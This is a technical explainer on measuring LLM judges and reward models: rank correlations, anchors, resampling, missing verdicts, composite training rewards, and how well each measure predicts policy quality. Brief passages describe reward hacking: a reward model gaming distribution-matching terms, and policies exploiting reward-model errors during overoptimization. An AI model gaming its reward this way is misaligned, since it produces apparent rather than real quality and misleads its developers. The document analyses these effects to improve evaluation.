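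The low values at the top of the ranking matter when checking whether a new system beats the best existing ones. The LLM judge's first choice came fifth in the human ranking, and the judge ranked the humans' first choice sixth. Some of this disagreement may be chance, because good systems score close together and people had judged only 27 queries.

Tau also changes if the systems being ranked start using the judge. Clarke and Dietz simulated this by having the LLM judge reorder every system's search results before evaluating them. Tau fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and was −0.40 among the top five. A tau measured on one set of systems may therefore no longer apply once developers build the judge into their products.

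When systems differ a lot in quality, system-level tau may barely distinguish good judges from bad ones. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2025) compared 42 sets of machine-made labels for how relevant a passage is to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. Agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.06 to 0.29, but system-level tau stayed between 0.83 and 0.95. The method with the highest tau gave the top label to 17 passages, while people gave it to 377. Its labels ranked the search systems almost exactly as the human labels did, but they would be a poor substitute for human labels in finding the best passages.

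The same effect occurs among responses to a single prompt. In the five-response example, models P, Q and R all have a tau of 0.8. If we leave out the two poor responses, D and E, tau falls to 0.33 for P and Q and rises to 1 for R. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that a larger and more varied set of systems can inflate a correlation even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart.

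### The choice of comparison model

Comparing every pair of systems requires a large number of judgments, so many benchmarks compare each system only with one fixed model, called an anchor. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models as the anchor on a benchmark of 750 prompts. For each anchor, they ranked all 22 models by their results against it, then compared this ranking with one based on the same judge's verdicts on every pair of models and one based on human votes on Chatbot Arena.

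With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, these were the results for the anchors with the highest and lowest agreement with the full pairwise ranking:

| Anchor | Tau with the full pairwise ranking | Tau with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| o3 | 0.82 | 0.32 |

Changing the anchor therefore changed tau by 0.14 against the pairwise ranking and by 0.19 against the human ranking. Tau against the human ranking was highest, at 0.58, with Qwen3 32B as the anchor, so its full range across anchors was 0.26.

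The strongest and weakest models made the worst anchors. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts couldn't show which of two other models was better. Detecting a small advantage also takes many prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that if one model wins 55% of the comparisons that separate it from another, a test needs 617 such comparisons. With o3 as the anchor, only 45% of comparisons separate two models, so the test would need about 1,372 prompts, compared with about 1,012 for the most informative anchor.

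The choice of reference ranking matters even more than the choice of anchor. Average tau over the 22 anchors was 0.90 against the pairwise ranking and 0.48 against the human ranking. The pairwise ranking came from the same judge, so it contains the same biases. A tau of 0.90 shows that the anchor method, which needs fewer comparisons, usually reproduces the judge's ranking from all the pairs, but it isn't evidence that the judge agrees with people.

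### How much tau varies by chance

Even a judge that ranks at random will sometimes get a high tau. If every order of n items is equally likely and there are no ties, tau averages 0 and its variance is

2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which shows how far from 0 a random judge's tau will typically be.

| Number of items | Standard deviation of tau |
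|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.16 |
| 75 | 0.08 |

With five responses, 5 of the 120 possible orders have a tau of at least 0.8. A random judge would therefore do at least as well as models P, Q and R on about 4% of prompts.

Averaging over prompts reduces this error. If the prompts are independent, the standard deviation of the average falls with the square root of the number of prompts. For a random judge with five responses per prompt, this standard deviation is 0.041 over 100 prompts and 0.013 over 1,000.

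The variance formula helps show whether a judge is better than chance. For a judge that is, we calculate the margin of error instead from s, the standard deviation of its tau values across prompts. With M prompts, the standard error of the average tau is s/√M. If s is 0.4 and there are 400 prompts, the standard error is 0.02, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.04 on either side of the average.

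When ranking systems, extra prompts make each system's average more precise but don't add more systems. Han and Kim had thousands of battles but only nine systems, so each additional reversed pair of systems lowers tau by 0.056. Luna's tau of 0.17 is less than one standard deviation above the average for a random order. Han and Kim also simulated judges that disagreed with people as often as the real ones did, but at random. Every real judge's tau was within the range of these simulations, so tau alone couldn't distinguish random disagreements from ones that favoured particular systems.

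### Why researchers should resample prompts

Counting pairs makes a test look larger than it is, because pairs from the same prompt share responses. A judge that badly overrates one of five responses can get four of the ten pairs wrong with that single mistake. For a judge that ranks five responses at random, tau has a standard deviation of 0.41, but treating the ten pairs as independent would give 0.32. With 20 responses the standard deviation is 0.16, and treating the pairs as independent would give less than half that, 0.07. Real judges may also find some prompts harder than others, which makes results for pairs within a prompt even more alike.

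Bootstrapping is a common way to estimate the error without a formula. It treats the existing prompts as a stand-in for all the prompts the researchers might have used:

1. Draw as many prompts as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the responses and scores for each prompt drawn.
3. Recalculate the whole measure, including any system averages or tie thresholds.
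4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two judges, researchers should use the same draw of prompts for both and record the difference between their values for each draw. An unusually hard draw will then lower both values, so much of its effect will cancel in the difference.

Han and Kim resampled battles 1,000 times within each pair of systems, keeping each battle's human vote and all its judges' verdicts together. Their median tau of 0.67 had an interval from 0.56 to 0.72. The interval covers the uncertainty from having a limited number of battles, but it doesn't show how the judges would rank a different set of nine systems.

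### When a judge gives no answer

An LLM judge may refuse to answer, run out of space or write a verdict that the program can't read. Suppose a judge gives usable verdicts on 900 of 1,000 pairs and is right on 720 of them. There are several ways to report its accuracy:

| Treatment of the 100 missing verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 80% |
| Count each as half right, like a tie | 77% |
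| Count each as wrong | 72% |

Leaving failures out inflates the score of a judge that fails mainly on hard pairs. Counting them as wrong makes sense if a failure would leave the real system without a usable choice. If the real system would retry, the test should also retry and record the number of attempts.

When a judge scores five responses separately, leaving out a response because its score is missing removes four of the ten pairs. Some programs instead record a missing score as 0, which can distort tau more. If model S's missing score for A, the best response, were recorded as 0, A would drop to last place and tau would fall from 1 to 0.2. If the missing score belonged to E, tau would stay at 1, because E was already last.

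Han and Kim had each judge assess every battle twice, with the responses in both orders, and treated the battle as missing for that judge if either output was unreadable or a refusal. They report that Claude Opus 5.5 refused 76 of 10,000 requests and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused 39, while the other three judges refused none. No judge had more than four unreadable outputs. At least 3,971 of the 4,000 battles remained for every judge, so another rule for missing battles could hardly have changed the results.

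Missing scores can also distort system averages if they leave systems scored on different prompts. Suppose X scores 9 on an easy prompt and 5 on a hard one, while Y scores 6 on the hard prompt and has no score for the easy one. X has the higher average, 7 against 6, although Y did better on the only prompt they share. Zouhar and colleagues address this with a model in which each score is the sum of the system's quality, the prompt's difficulty and random error. Here the model would estimate a 10 for Y on the easy prompt, raising Y's average to 8, above X's 7.

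The estimate assumes that Y's advantage is the same on every prompt. It may also be wrong if the score is missing because of what Y wrote. For example, if a judge refuses to read a dangerous answer, the missing score might have been the lowest.

### What readers need to know about a value

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, gives a fuller account of how well its LLM judge agrees with human graders. It reports their correlation, the average size of their disagreements in grade points, and their agreement on who passes. It also reports the reliability of a single human grader and of the graders' average.

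To interpret a single tau or accuracy figure, readers need at least the following information:

- whether it compares responses within prompts, pools all scores or ranks systems, and how it averages over prompts
- the number of prompts, responses per prompt and systems, and how the researchers chose them
- the source and reliability of the consensus, and the anchor model if there was one
- the formula, including its treatment of ties, and how often the judge and the consensus tied
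- the number of missing outputs for each judge and system, and the rule for handling them
- a confidence interval, with a note of whether the researchers resampled prompts, pairs or something else

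## What happens when the measures disagree or are combined into one score?

Different measures can favour different reward models. Anyone who has to pick one model, or train one with reinforcement learning, has to settle the disagreement, usually with a weighted sum of the measures. But a measure's weight is often a poor guide to how much that measure affects the result.

### Three measures on RABench

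Yu and colleagues tested nine models on RABench, including RewardAnything-8B, the reward model they trained. They multiply tau and NDCG by 100. The last column gives the tau that each accuracy would imply if there were no ties.

| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Tau | NDCG | Tau implied by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5 | 64.90 | 97.18 | 65.0 |
| RewardAnything-8B | 81.9 | 65.27 | 97.84 | 63.8 |
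| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7 | 61.49 | 96.89 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8 | 60.10 | 84.25 | 45.6 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 71.4 | 42.90 | 93.67 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3 | 53.00 | 87.49 | 42.6 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 64.8 | 29.54 | 91.42 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 64.3 | 30.95 | 92.46 | 28.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0 | 26.07 | 91.03 | 26.0 |

GPT-4.1 has the highest accuracy, by 0.6 points, while RewardAnything-8B has the highest tau, by 0.4 points, and the highest NDCG. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and with 1,002 rankings, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

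The three measures agree on the order of 25 of the 36 pairs of models. Nine of the 11 disagreements involve Gemini 2.5 Pro or Qwen3-8B. Gemini has the fourth-highest tau but the lowest NDCG, below that of Skywork, whose tau is only 26.07. The seven models other than Gemini and Qwen3-8B come in the same order by tau and by NDCG.

Gemini's tau is also about 14 points higher than its accuracy implies, and Qwen3-8B's is about 10 points higher. For five of the other models, tau matches the value implied by accuracy to within about 0.1. The paper doesn't explain the gaps, so any explanation is a guess. Ties could produce them if accuracy counted ties as misses and tau didn't, but a few ties would hardly lower NDCG so much.

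Another possibility is that outputs with no usable ranking counted as zero for accuracy and NDCG but were left out of the average tau. If Gemini failed on 9% of the rankings, its accuracy on the rest would be 80%, which fits its tau. Gemini and Qwen3-8B both write out their reasoning before they answer, so they may have reached the output limit more often than most of the others. But this doesn't fit all the scores, because Gemini's NDCG on the remaining rankings would be about 93, while DeepSeek-V3 has 97 with a similar tau. If this explanation is right, Gemini's tau would be more useful than its accuracy to a developer who can retry failed requests.

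Yu and colleagues also report the variance of each model's scores, which is 123.04 for Skywork and 1.46 for RewardAnything-8B. These figures aren't comparable because RewardAnything scores responses from 1 to 5, while Skywork's scores have no fixed scale.

### The reward that trained RewardAnything

During its own training, RewardAnything-8B wrote judgements of lists of responses, and Yu and colleagues rewarded each judgement with

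reward = 0.15 × format + 0.85 × accuracy

The format part is a weighted sum of five checks. They cover the written reasoning, whether the output's code format is valid, whether all required fields are present, what share of responses have scores, and whether the scores are consistent with the ranked list.

The accuracy part is a weighted sum of four measures:

- the weighted reversed-pair penalty
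- score-distribution matching
- partial credit for scores close to the true ones
- ranking agreement, which combines Kendall's tau with top-k agreement

The paper doesn't give the weights in either sum or the formulas for the four measures, so other researchers can't reproduce the reward exactly or work out how much the gap penalty contributed.

Yu and colleagues retrained the model with parts of the reward changed. These are the accuracies on RABench:

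| Version | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full reward | 81.9 |
| Exact matching in place of the relative signals | 78.2 |
| No format part | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.3 |

In the second version, the model earned credit only for exact matches with the consensus. Accuracy was 3.7 points lower than with the full reward, which suggests that graded rewards are useful. But the change replaced all the relative signals at once, so we can't tell whether the gap penalty helped on its own. Exact matching alone raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 6.9 points, compared with 10.6 for the full reward. Part of that 6.9-point gain may come from the model learning to write usable outputs, if it often failed to do so before training.

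Removing the format part cost 3.4 points, almost as much as replacing the relative signals, although its weight was only 0.15.

The comparison also uses only pairwise accuracy, so it can't show whether the gap penalty made the remaining errors less serious or whether distribution matching made the scores more realistic.

### Why the stated weights can mislead

In a composite score, a measure with a small weight can still decide which model ranks higher. Models P and Q from the five-response example have weighted accuracies (1 − W) of 0.990 and 0.923, and top-1 agreement of 0 and 1. P leads by 0.067 on the first measure and Q leads by 1 on the second, so a weighted sum of the two favors Q unless weighted accuracy has more than about 15 times the weight of top-1 agreement. If a developer gave weighted accuracy ten times the weight, expecting it to dominate, Q would still score higher because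 of its top-1 agreement.

The threshold also depends on how the developer writes the gap term. Gap-weighted tau (1 − 2W) has twice the range of weighted accuracy, so if the developer uses tau, Q wins when top-1 agreement has at least about two-fifteenths of the gap term's weight. Scale also matters in training: *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that when there are several rewards, rescaling them can change which outputs are favored by group relative policy optimization.

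We can illustrate how a fuller composite behaves by giving equal weight to simple versions of the four measures that Yu and colleagues use, though this is not their formula. Distribution matching is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the rounded scores. Ranking agreement is the average of top-1 agreement and tau rescaled to 0–1, with ties counted as half right. The table adds two models whose scores don't depend on the responses' content. One gives every response a 3, and the other assigns the five consensus scores in random order, so its values are averages.

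| | Weighted accuracy | Distribution matching | Partial credit | Ranking agreement | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (swaps D and E) | 0.99 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Q (swaps B and C) | 0.92 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| U (ties A–B and D–E) | 0.99 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| P (swaps A and B) | 0.99 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| S (perfect order, bunched scores) | 1 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.76 |
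| Random order | 0.50 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| All 3s | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| T (reverses everything) | 0 | 1 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.33 |

T gets the maximum score for distribution matching, which makes up most of its composite score, even though it ranks every pair wrong. S always picks the best response, but its composite score is lower than that of P, which picks the second best. The composite would therefore rank S and P in the wrong order for best-of-n selection.

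The random model cannot judge responses, yet it gets a respectable-looking composite score of 0.61. Composite scores are therefore hard to interpret without a baseline like this one.

A reward model in training can exploit these terms. It can earn the distribution reward by learning how often each score usually occurs and matching those frequencies, even if it assigns the scores to the wrong responses. If the gap penalty did not apply to ties, giving every response a 3 would also earn a higher composite score, 0.60 instead of 0.48.

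Multiplying the terms instead of adding them would give T a score of zero. But any model with a zero on one term would also score zero overall, however well it did on the others. Multiplication therefore suits only terms on which a useful model should never score zero.

### Weights during reinforcement learning

Yu and colleagues trained RewardAnything with group relative policy optimization, using groups of 20 judgements of the same list. A component of the reward therefore matters only if it varies within a group. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a judge's score does not affect how the outputs are ranked if it is the same throughout a group. A format reward with a weight of 0.15 likewise has almost no effect once the model reliably writes well-formed judgements.

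At the other extreme, *Decomposer* (2026), a method for turning symbolic music into programs, warns that components with high variance can dominate a weighted sum. Suppose the gap term has a weight of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.05 within the group, while top-1 agreement has a weight of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two vary independently, their contributions to the variance of the total are

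- gap term: (0.7 × 0.05)² = 0.0012
- top-1 agreement: (0.3 × 0.5)² = 0.0225

Top-1 agreement has a stated weight of 30% but supplies 95% of the variation that drives training. *Two is better than one* (2026) measured a similar imbalance while training a language model with two rewards on different scales. One reward's effect on the gradient was about ten times the other's, and standardizing each reward first gave higher accuracy.

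That remedy comes from *GDPO* (2026), which standardizes each component within the group before applying the weights. In the example, the gap term would then supply 84% of the variation. But standardizing doesn't remove the effect of correlation. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards increase each other's influence on the total. Suppose we standardize tau, gap-weighted tau and top-1 agreement and weight them equally. If the first two have a correlation of 0.9 and neither is correlated with the third, they account for 79% of the variation, compared with two-thirds if all three were uncorrelated. Adding several similar measures of order therefore also gives order more weight in the total.

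Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, only partly standardized the rewards when they trained an LLM judge for Indian languages at the company Gnani.AI. Their judge gives two responses a helpfulness score each and says which is better and by how much. Its training reward has these terms:

| Part of the judgement | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the better response | +4 |
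| Errors in the two scores and in the size of the preference | A penalty that grows with the error |
| Scores contradict the stated preference | −0.5 |
| Unreadable output | −8 |

Picking the better response earned the largest positive reward, +4, but in 78% of groups all the judgements picked the same side, so only the smaller terms could separate one judgement from another. Raj and colleagues subtracted the group's average reward but didn't divide by its standard deviation, because dividing would have magnified small differences in the error penalties.

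They also added a form of distribution matching, which compared how often the judge and the reference labels used each level of preference across a batch of examples. The total variation distance between the two distributions, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.327 to 0.083 without a loss of accuracy. Distribution matching can therefore be useful alongside rewards for correct choices.

Discarding data can also change the balance. In a later experiment, Raj and colleagues trained a language model on a mixture in which their judge scored the answers to 70% of the prompts and automatic right-or-wrong checks scored the rest. The training program discarded any group of answers that all passed or all failed. This removed 35–49% of the automatically checked groups and none of the judge's, so the intended 70:30 mixture became about 80:20. The team missed the problem because they monitored only the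 judge's groups.

### Other rewards built from ranking measures

In their work on pooling the preferences of different countries, Srewa and colleagues trained a small language model to rank four survey answers by popularity. They compared three rewards:

- Kendall's tau
- a "Borda" reward, which gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for having the right answer in first, second, third and fourth place
- an exact-match reward, which gives 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for any other

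Suppose the correct order is W, X, Y, Z. The order X, W, Z, Y makes two small mistakes and has a tau of 0.33, but its Borda reward is 0, the same as for the complete reversal Z, Y, X, W. However, the Borda reward distinguishes a mistake at the top from one at the bottom. Swapping the first two answers gives a Borda reward of 0.3 and swapping the last two gives 0.7, while tau is 0.67 in both cases.

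Srewa and colleagues found that training on one measure didn't always improve the others. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 0.38 on tau and 0.50 on the Borda measure. With the tau reward and their preferred method of pooling countries, tau rose to 0.58 but the Borda measure fell slightly, to 0.47. With the Borda reward, the Borda measure rose to 0.61. They recommend the Borda reward for ranking tasks.

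In a second task, the model predicted what share of people would choose each answer. Training it to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true shares reduced that divergence from 0.40 to about 0.2 and raised tau from 0.28 to between 0.33 and 0.43. Training on tau also improved the order but made the predicted shares less accurate, raising the divergence to nearly 0.5. A model that predicts every answer's share exactly must also rank the answers correctly, whereas a reward model can match the overall spread of scores and still rank them wrongly.

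Search researchers have tried both simple and composite rewards. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes rewards that range from a check on whether the model found the best document to sums of several ranking measures. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonRank*, trained a language model to rank passages for a search query with

reward = NDCG@10 + 0.2 × recall@10 + 0.1 × rank-biased overlap

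Here "@10" means that only the first ten places count, and recall is the share of all relevant passages that appear there. The model ranks 100 passages in overlapping windows of 20, starting from the bottom. Each window's top ten go into the next window, so a relevant passage can still rise from tenth place but not from eleventh.

Liu and colleagues give an example with two relevant passages in a window. Placing them first and eleventh gives an NDCG of 0.61 but loses one of them. Placing them ninth and tenth gives only 0.36 but keeps both, which may lead to a better final ranking. With the weights the researchers chose, the first placement still gets the higher combined score. Adding recall brings the totals to 0.71 and 0.56, and rank-biased overlap can add at most 0.1, too little to close the gap. For the second placement to score higher, the weight on recall would have to be just above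 0.5, which was the highest value they tried.

The composite still did better overall, with the 7-billion-parameter version averaging 35.74 across 12 search datasets, compared with 34.20 when trained on NDCG alone. Training on NDCG alone did better on three of the 12, including biology (59.6 against 56.7). As with RewardAnything, the experiment removed several terms together, so it can't separate the effect of recall from that of rank-biased overlap. A 0.6-billion-parameter model in *Re³Rank* (2026) has since outscored the largest version of ReasonRank on another set of tests.

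Adding terms to a score can also make results worse. In *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026), a model learned to recommend items, with one correct item per case. Training on NDCG alone gave better results on every measure than training on an average of NDCG and recall. Recall gives the same credit for tenth place as for first, so averaging it with NDCG halves the advantage of ranking the item higher. ReasonRank had a separate reason to include recall, because a passage had to reach the next window, but this recommendation task had no second stage.

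Even rescaling one measure may change a composite. *REARANK* (2025) compared three rewards for ranking documents, all based on NDCG:

- the NDCG score itself
- that score divided by the best score possible with the documents being ranked
- the improvement in the score over the original ranking

The second gave the steadiest learning. For any one query, the three differ only by a constant or a positive multiplier, so standardizing them within a group would give identical results if the reward contained nothing else. REARANK also rewards correct formatting, so rescaling the ranking term changes its weight relative to the formatting term, which may explain part of the difference.

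### One composite, separate results, minimums or priorities

Reinforcement learning of this kind needs a single number for each output, so a composite is hard to avoid in training. An evaluation can report the measures separately, which shows where a model is weak and often shows which model is better without any weights. In the composite table, R is at least as good as P on every measure, so it wins or ties under any positive weights. Only comparisons such as P against Q require deciding which errors matter more.

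A composite can also hide this kind of trade-off. If top-1 agreement had exactly 0.067 times the weight of the gap term, P and Q would get the same total despite making different errors. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training image-captioning models, proves that ordinary group relative policy optimization can't distinguish outputs with the same weighted sum.

Researchers who report several measures can emphasize whichever one makes their model look best. Choosing the main measure before running the test reduces this risk. If a combined score is necessary, researchers should publish its weights and formulas along with each component's result.

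Setting a minimum for each measure prevents a good result on one from making up for failure on another. For example, a developer who needs realistic scores could require an average partial credit of 0.8, which would exclude both S and T. But this cutoff would pass a model at 0.81 and fail one at 0.79, even if the difference is due to chance. Requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed the minimum is safer, but it needs a larger test. Minimums alone also make a poor training reward, because a model far below the minimum gets no credit for improving until it reaches it.

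A fixed order of priority works well when one requirement comes first. Raj and colleagues limited the reward for readable judgements to between −6 and 4 before a final adjustment for the distribution of preferences. Unreadable output got −8, so no readable judgement, however wrong, scored lower. Liu and colleagues similarly gave ranking rewards only to outputs in the right format.

Priorities are harder to apply to measures such as accuracy and tau. Exact ties are rare, so the second measure would almost never be used. Treating small differences as ties can produce a cycle. Suppose models X, Y and Z have accuracies of 80.0%, 80.8% and 81.6%, and X has the highest tau and Z the lowest. If tau is used to rank any two models whose accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, X beats Y and Y beats Z, but Z beats X on accuracy.

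Priorities can also be written into a judge's instructions. Yu and colleagues tested RewardAnything on pairs of a short correct response and a longer wrong one. Accuracy was noticeably lower when the instructions made correctness and length equally important than when they put correctness first. It reached 81.6% when length mattered only between equally correct responses, and 82.5% when the model was told to ignore length. The result shows that equal weights left the judge without a clear rule when the two goals conflicted. It doesn't show that correctness should always come first, because the test always counted the correct response as the better one.

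## Which measures predict the quality of the resulting policy?

Deciding how to weigh the measures would be easier if one of them reliably predicted how good a policy a reward model produces. To test this, researchers measure how well each of several reward models agrees with a reference, then use each model to train a policy or choose among a policy's responses. They then check whether higher agreement led to better results. Because training takes a lot of compute, the main training experiments used only nine to 17 reward models, too few for small differences between measures to mean much.

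Which measures predict the policy's quality can also depend on how long training lasts. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes **overoptimization**, a common pattern in which the policy's score from the reward model keeps rising during training, but its true quality often rises for a while and then falls. The decline happens because the policy has learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

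Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced a common way to study this without paying people to judge every policy. A large "gold" reward model replaces the human judges. It labels the data for training other reward models and later measures the true quality of the policies. However, human preferences may be harder to learn than those of a gold model.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

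In 2024, Frick and colleagues ran one of the few experiments in which people judged the resulting policies. They took nine of the leading reward models of the time and used each to train its own copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

1. The language model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Each reward model scored them all. Its highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a response from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The random ranks were the same for all nine reward models.
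3. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained the language model to make the chosen responses likelier than the rejected ones. It uses a fixed set of pairs, so the policy doesn't write new responses during training.
4. Chatbot Arena users compared the resulting policies without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

These are the results for four of the nine, with each reward model's agreement with earlier human votes:

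| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | System-level tau | Arena score of its policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.82 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.78 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.57 | 1204 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.84 | 1173 |

The untrained language model scored 1178, so training with the Skywork model didn't help. Three other reward models also produced policies that scored slightly below 1178, although all four differences were within the margin of error.

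Across all nine reward models, pairwise accuracy on human votes best predicted the policy's score. System-level tau and Spearman's rho had almost no correlation with that score. This is probably because mistakes can cancel out when a reward model ranks whole systems, but each mistake still puts a worse response into the training data.

This result is not evidence against Kendall's tau within a prompt, because the human votes covered only two responses per prompt. With two responses and no ties, prompt-level tau would have predicted the policies' scores exactly as well as accuracy did.

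A reward model's accuracy on its weaker subjects may predict policy quality especially well. Frick and colleagues divided the prompts into categories such as hard prompts, coding and maths. When they summarized each reward model by a value near the bottom of its category accuracies, the correlation with the policies' scores reached 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. For nearly every other measure, low values also predicted better than averages did, but all these comparisons used the same nine policies.

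With so few policies, the correlations are imprecise. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their evaluation and the policies' scores. A standard calculation for nine data points gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, so the data can't show that a correlation of 0.80 is better than one of 0.77. The researchers also looked at many measures and categories, so some high values are likely by chance.

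Voters' preference for certain styles may also have contributed. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the policies' scores for style, the correlations with agreement on human votes fell slightly, while the correlations with tests of factual correctness did not change.

### A direct comparison of the measures

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, did test tau within a prompt. They trained ten reward models on the same data, but randomly flipped a different share of the preference labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as imperfect versions of it, which gave 90 combinations.

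They measured each policy by the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

(policy's gain in gold score) / (gain of a policy optimized directly for the gold score)

A value of 1 means the imperfect reward model worked as well as the gold one, and 0 means it brought no improvement. The policies came from best-of-n selection with 1,280 responses per prompt and from proximal policy optimization (PPO), with no penalty for moving away from the initial policy.

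When reward models were ranked by pairwise accuracy on RewardBench and by the quality of the policies they produced, the Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.47 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies.

Wen and colleagues then scored five responses per prompt and tried other measures. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each measure and policy performance.

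| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Pairwise accuracy, five responses | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| NDCG, using ranks in place of scores | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Reciprocal of the top choice's true rank | 0.650 | 0.675 |
| Share of the possible gain in best-of-five | 0.666 | 0.670 |
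| Chatterjee's ξ | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Apart from calibration error, the measures based on five responses predicted policy quality almost equally well. Tau and accuracy contain the same information when computed on the same responses without ties, so their correlations with policy quality should be identical. They differ by 0.009 for best-of-n and 0.015 for PPO, presumably because of ties or details of sampling. Most of the other gaps between these measures are no larger, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer tau, rho or NDCG.

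Chatterjee's ξ has the highest values but would be a risky choice. It sorts the responses by true score and adds up the jumps in the reward model's ranks from each response to the next:

ξ = 1 − 3 × (sum of the jumps) / (n² − 1)

Model S orders the five example responses perfectly, which gives four jumps of one place and a ξ of 0.5, the maximum for a list of this length. Model T reverses the order, which also gives four jumps of one place and so the same ξ. This probably did little harm in the experiment because random label noise weakens a reward model's agreement but seldom reverses it.

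Expected calibration error compares the confidence implied by the score gaps with how often the reward model is right. It was the only measure compared that assessed the scale of the scores, and it had almost no ability to predict policy quality. A weak result is unsurprising for best-of-n, which ignores scale. The PPO result is more informative, but the reward models were trained in nearly the same way, so their scores may have had similar scales.

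Using more responses per prompt improved prediction more reliably than changing the measure. For a fixed total number of responses, five responses to each of a few prompts generally predicted better than two responses to each of many, although the advantage shrank in larger tests. Ranking more responses also takes more human work. When Wen and colleagues simulated noisy annotators and fixed the number of comparisons they could make, extra responses still helped predict best-of-n results, with quickly diminishing returns, but gave no significant advantage for PPO.

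The main limitation of these results is that the reward models differed mostly in random label noise. Real reward models also have systematic faults, such as a preference for long answers. When Wen and colleagues instead varied the amount of training data in another best-of-n experiment, accuracy correlated much less with policy performance, possibly because the models were very similar.

### How equal accuracy can lead to different policies

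Wen and colleagues also calculated what should happen if a reward model's score were the true score plus independent random noise, with both following normal distributions. Selecting for a high score then also selects for lucky noise, so only part of any gain is real:

real share of the gain = (variance of true scores) / (variance of true scores + variance of noise)

Under these assumptions, the real share also equals sin²(π × (pairwise accuracy − ½)), with the angle in radians. At 60% accuracy, about 10% of the reward model's apparent gain is true improvement. The share rises to half at 75% accuracy and about 90% at 90% accuracy.

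In this simple case, accuracy would predict the outcome exactly, and true quality would never fall as selection became stronger. In the real results, true scores hardly fell under heavy best-of-n selection with one gold model, but with another they fell noticeably for nearly every imperfect reward model, even though some had similar accuracy. The mistakes therefore can't all have been independent noise.

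*R-Align* (2026) suggests that some correct choices are also less useful than others. It compares two measures of generative reward models on the HelpSteer3 dataset. Label accuracy counts how often the model picks the right response, while the paper's F-Score also takes the quality of its written reasoning into account. Label accuracy correlated at 0.37 with the performance of the trained policies, compared with 0.95 for F-Score. The reward models' accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, which left little variation for predicting differences between the policies. Still, a reward model that picks the right response for a bad reason may fail when training produces different responses.

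### Best-of-n is easier to predict than training

Malik and colleagues found a similar difference between best-of-n and PPO with much newer reward models. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses on seven tests of skills such as maths, coding and factual knowledge. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their average results on these tests. The wide range of quality among the models probably raised this correlation.

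Accuracy on the maths questions predicted performance in maths and coding especially well. Wen and colleagues had seen something similar in best-of-n, where accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with results on maths prompts. With PPO the correlation was only 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt affects the policy's answers to others.

Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Poor reward models led to poor policies, but reward models with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO.

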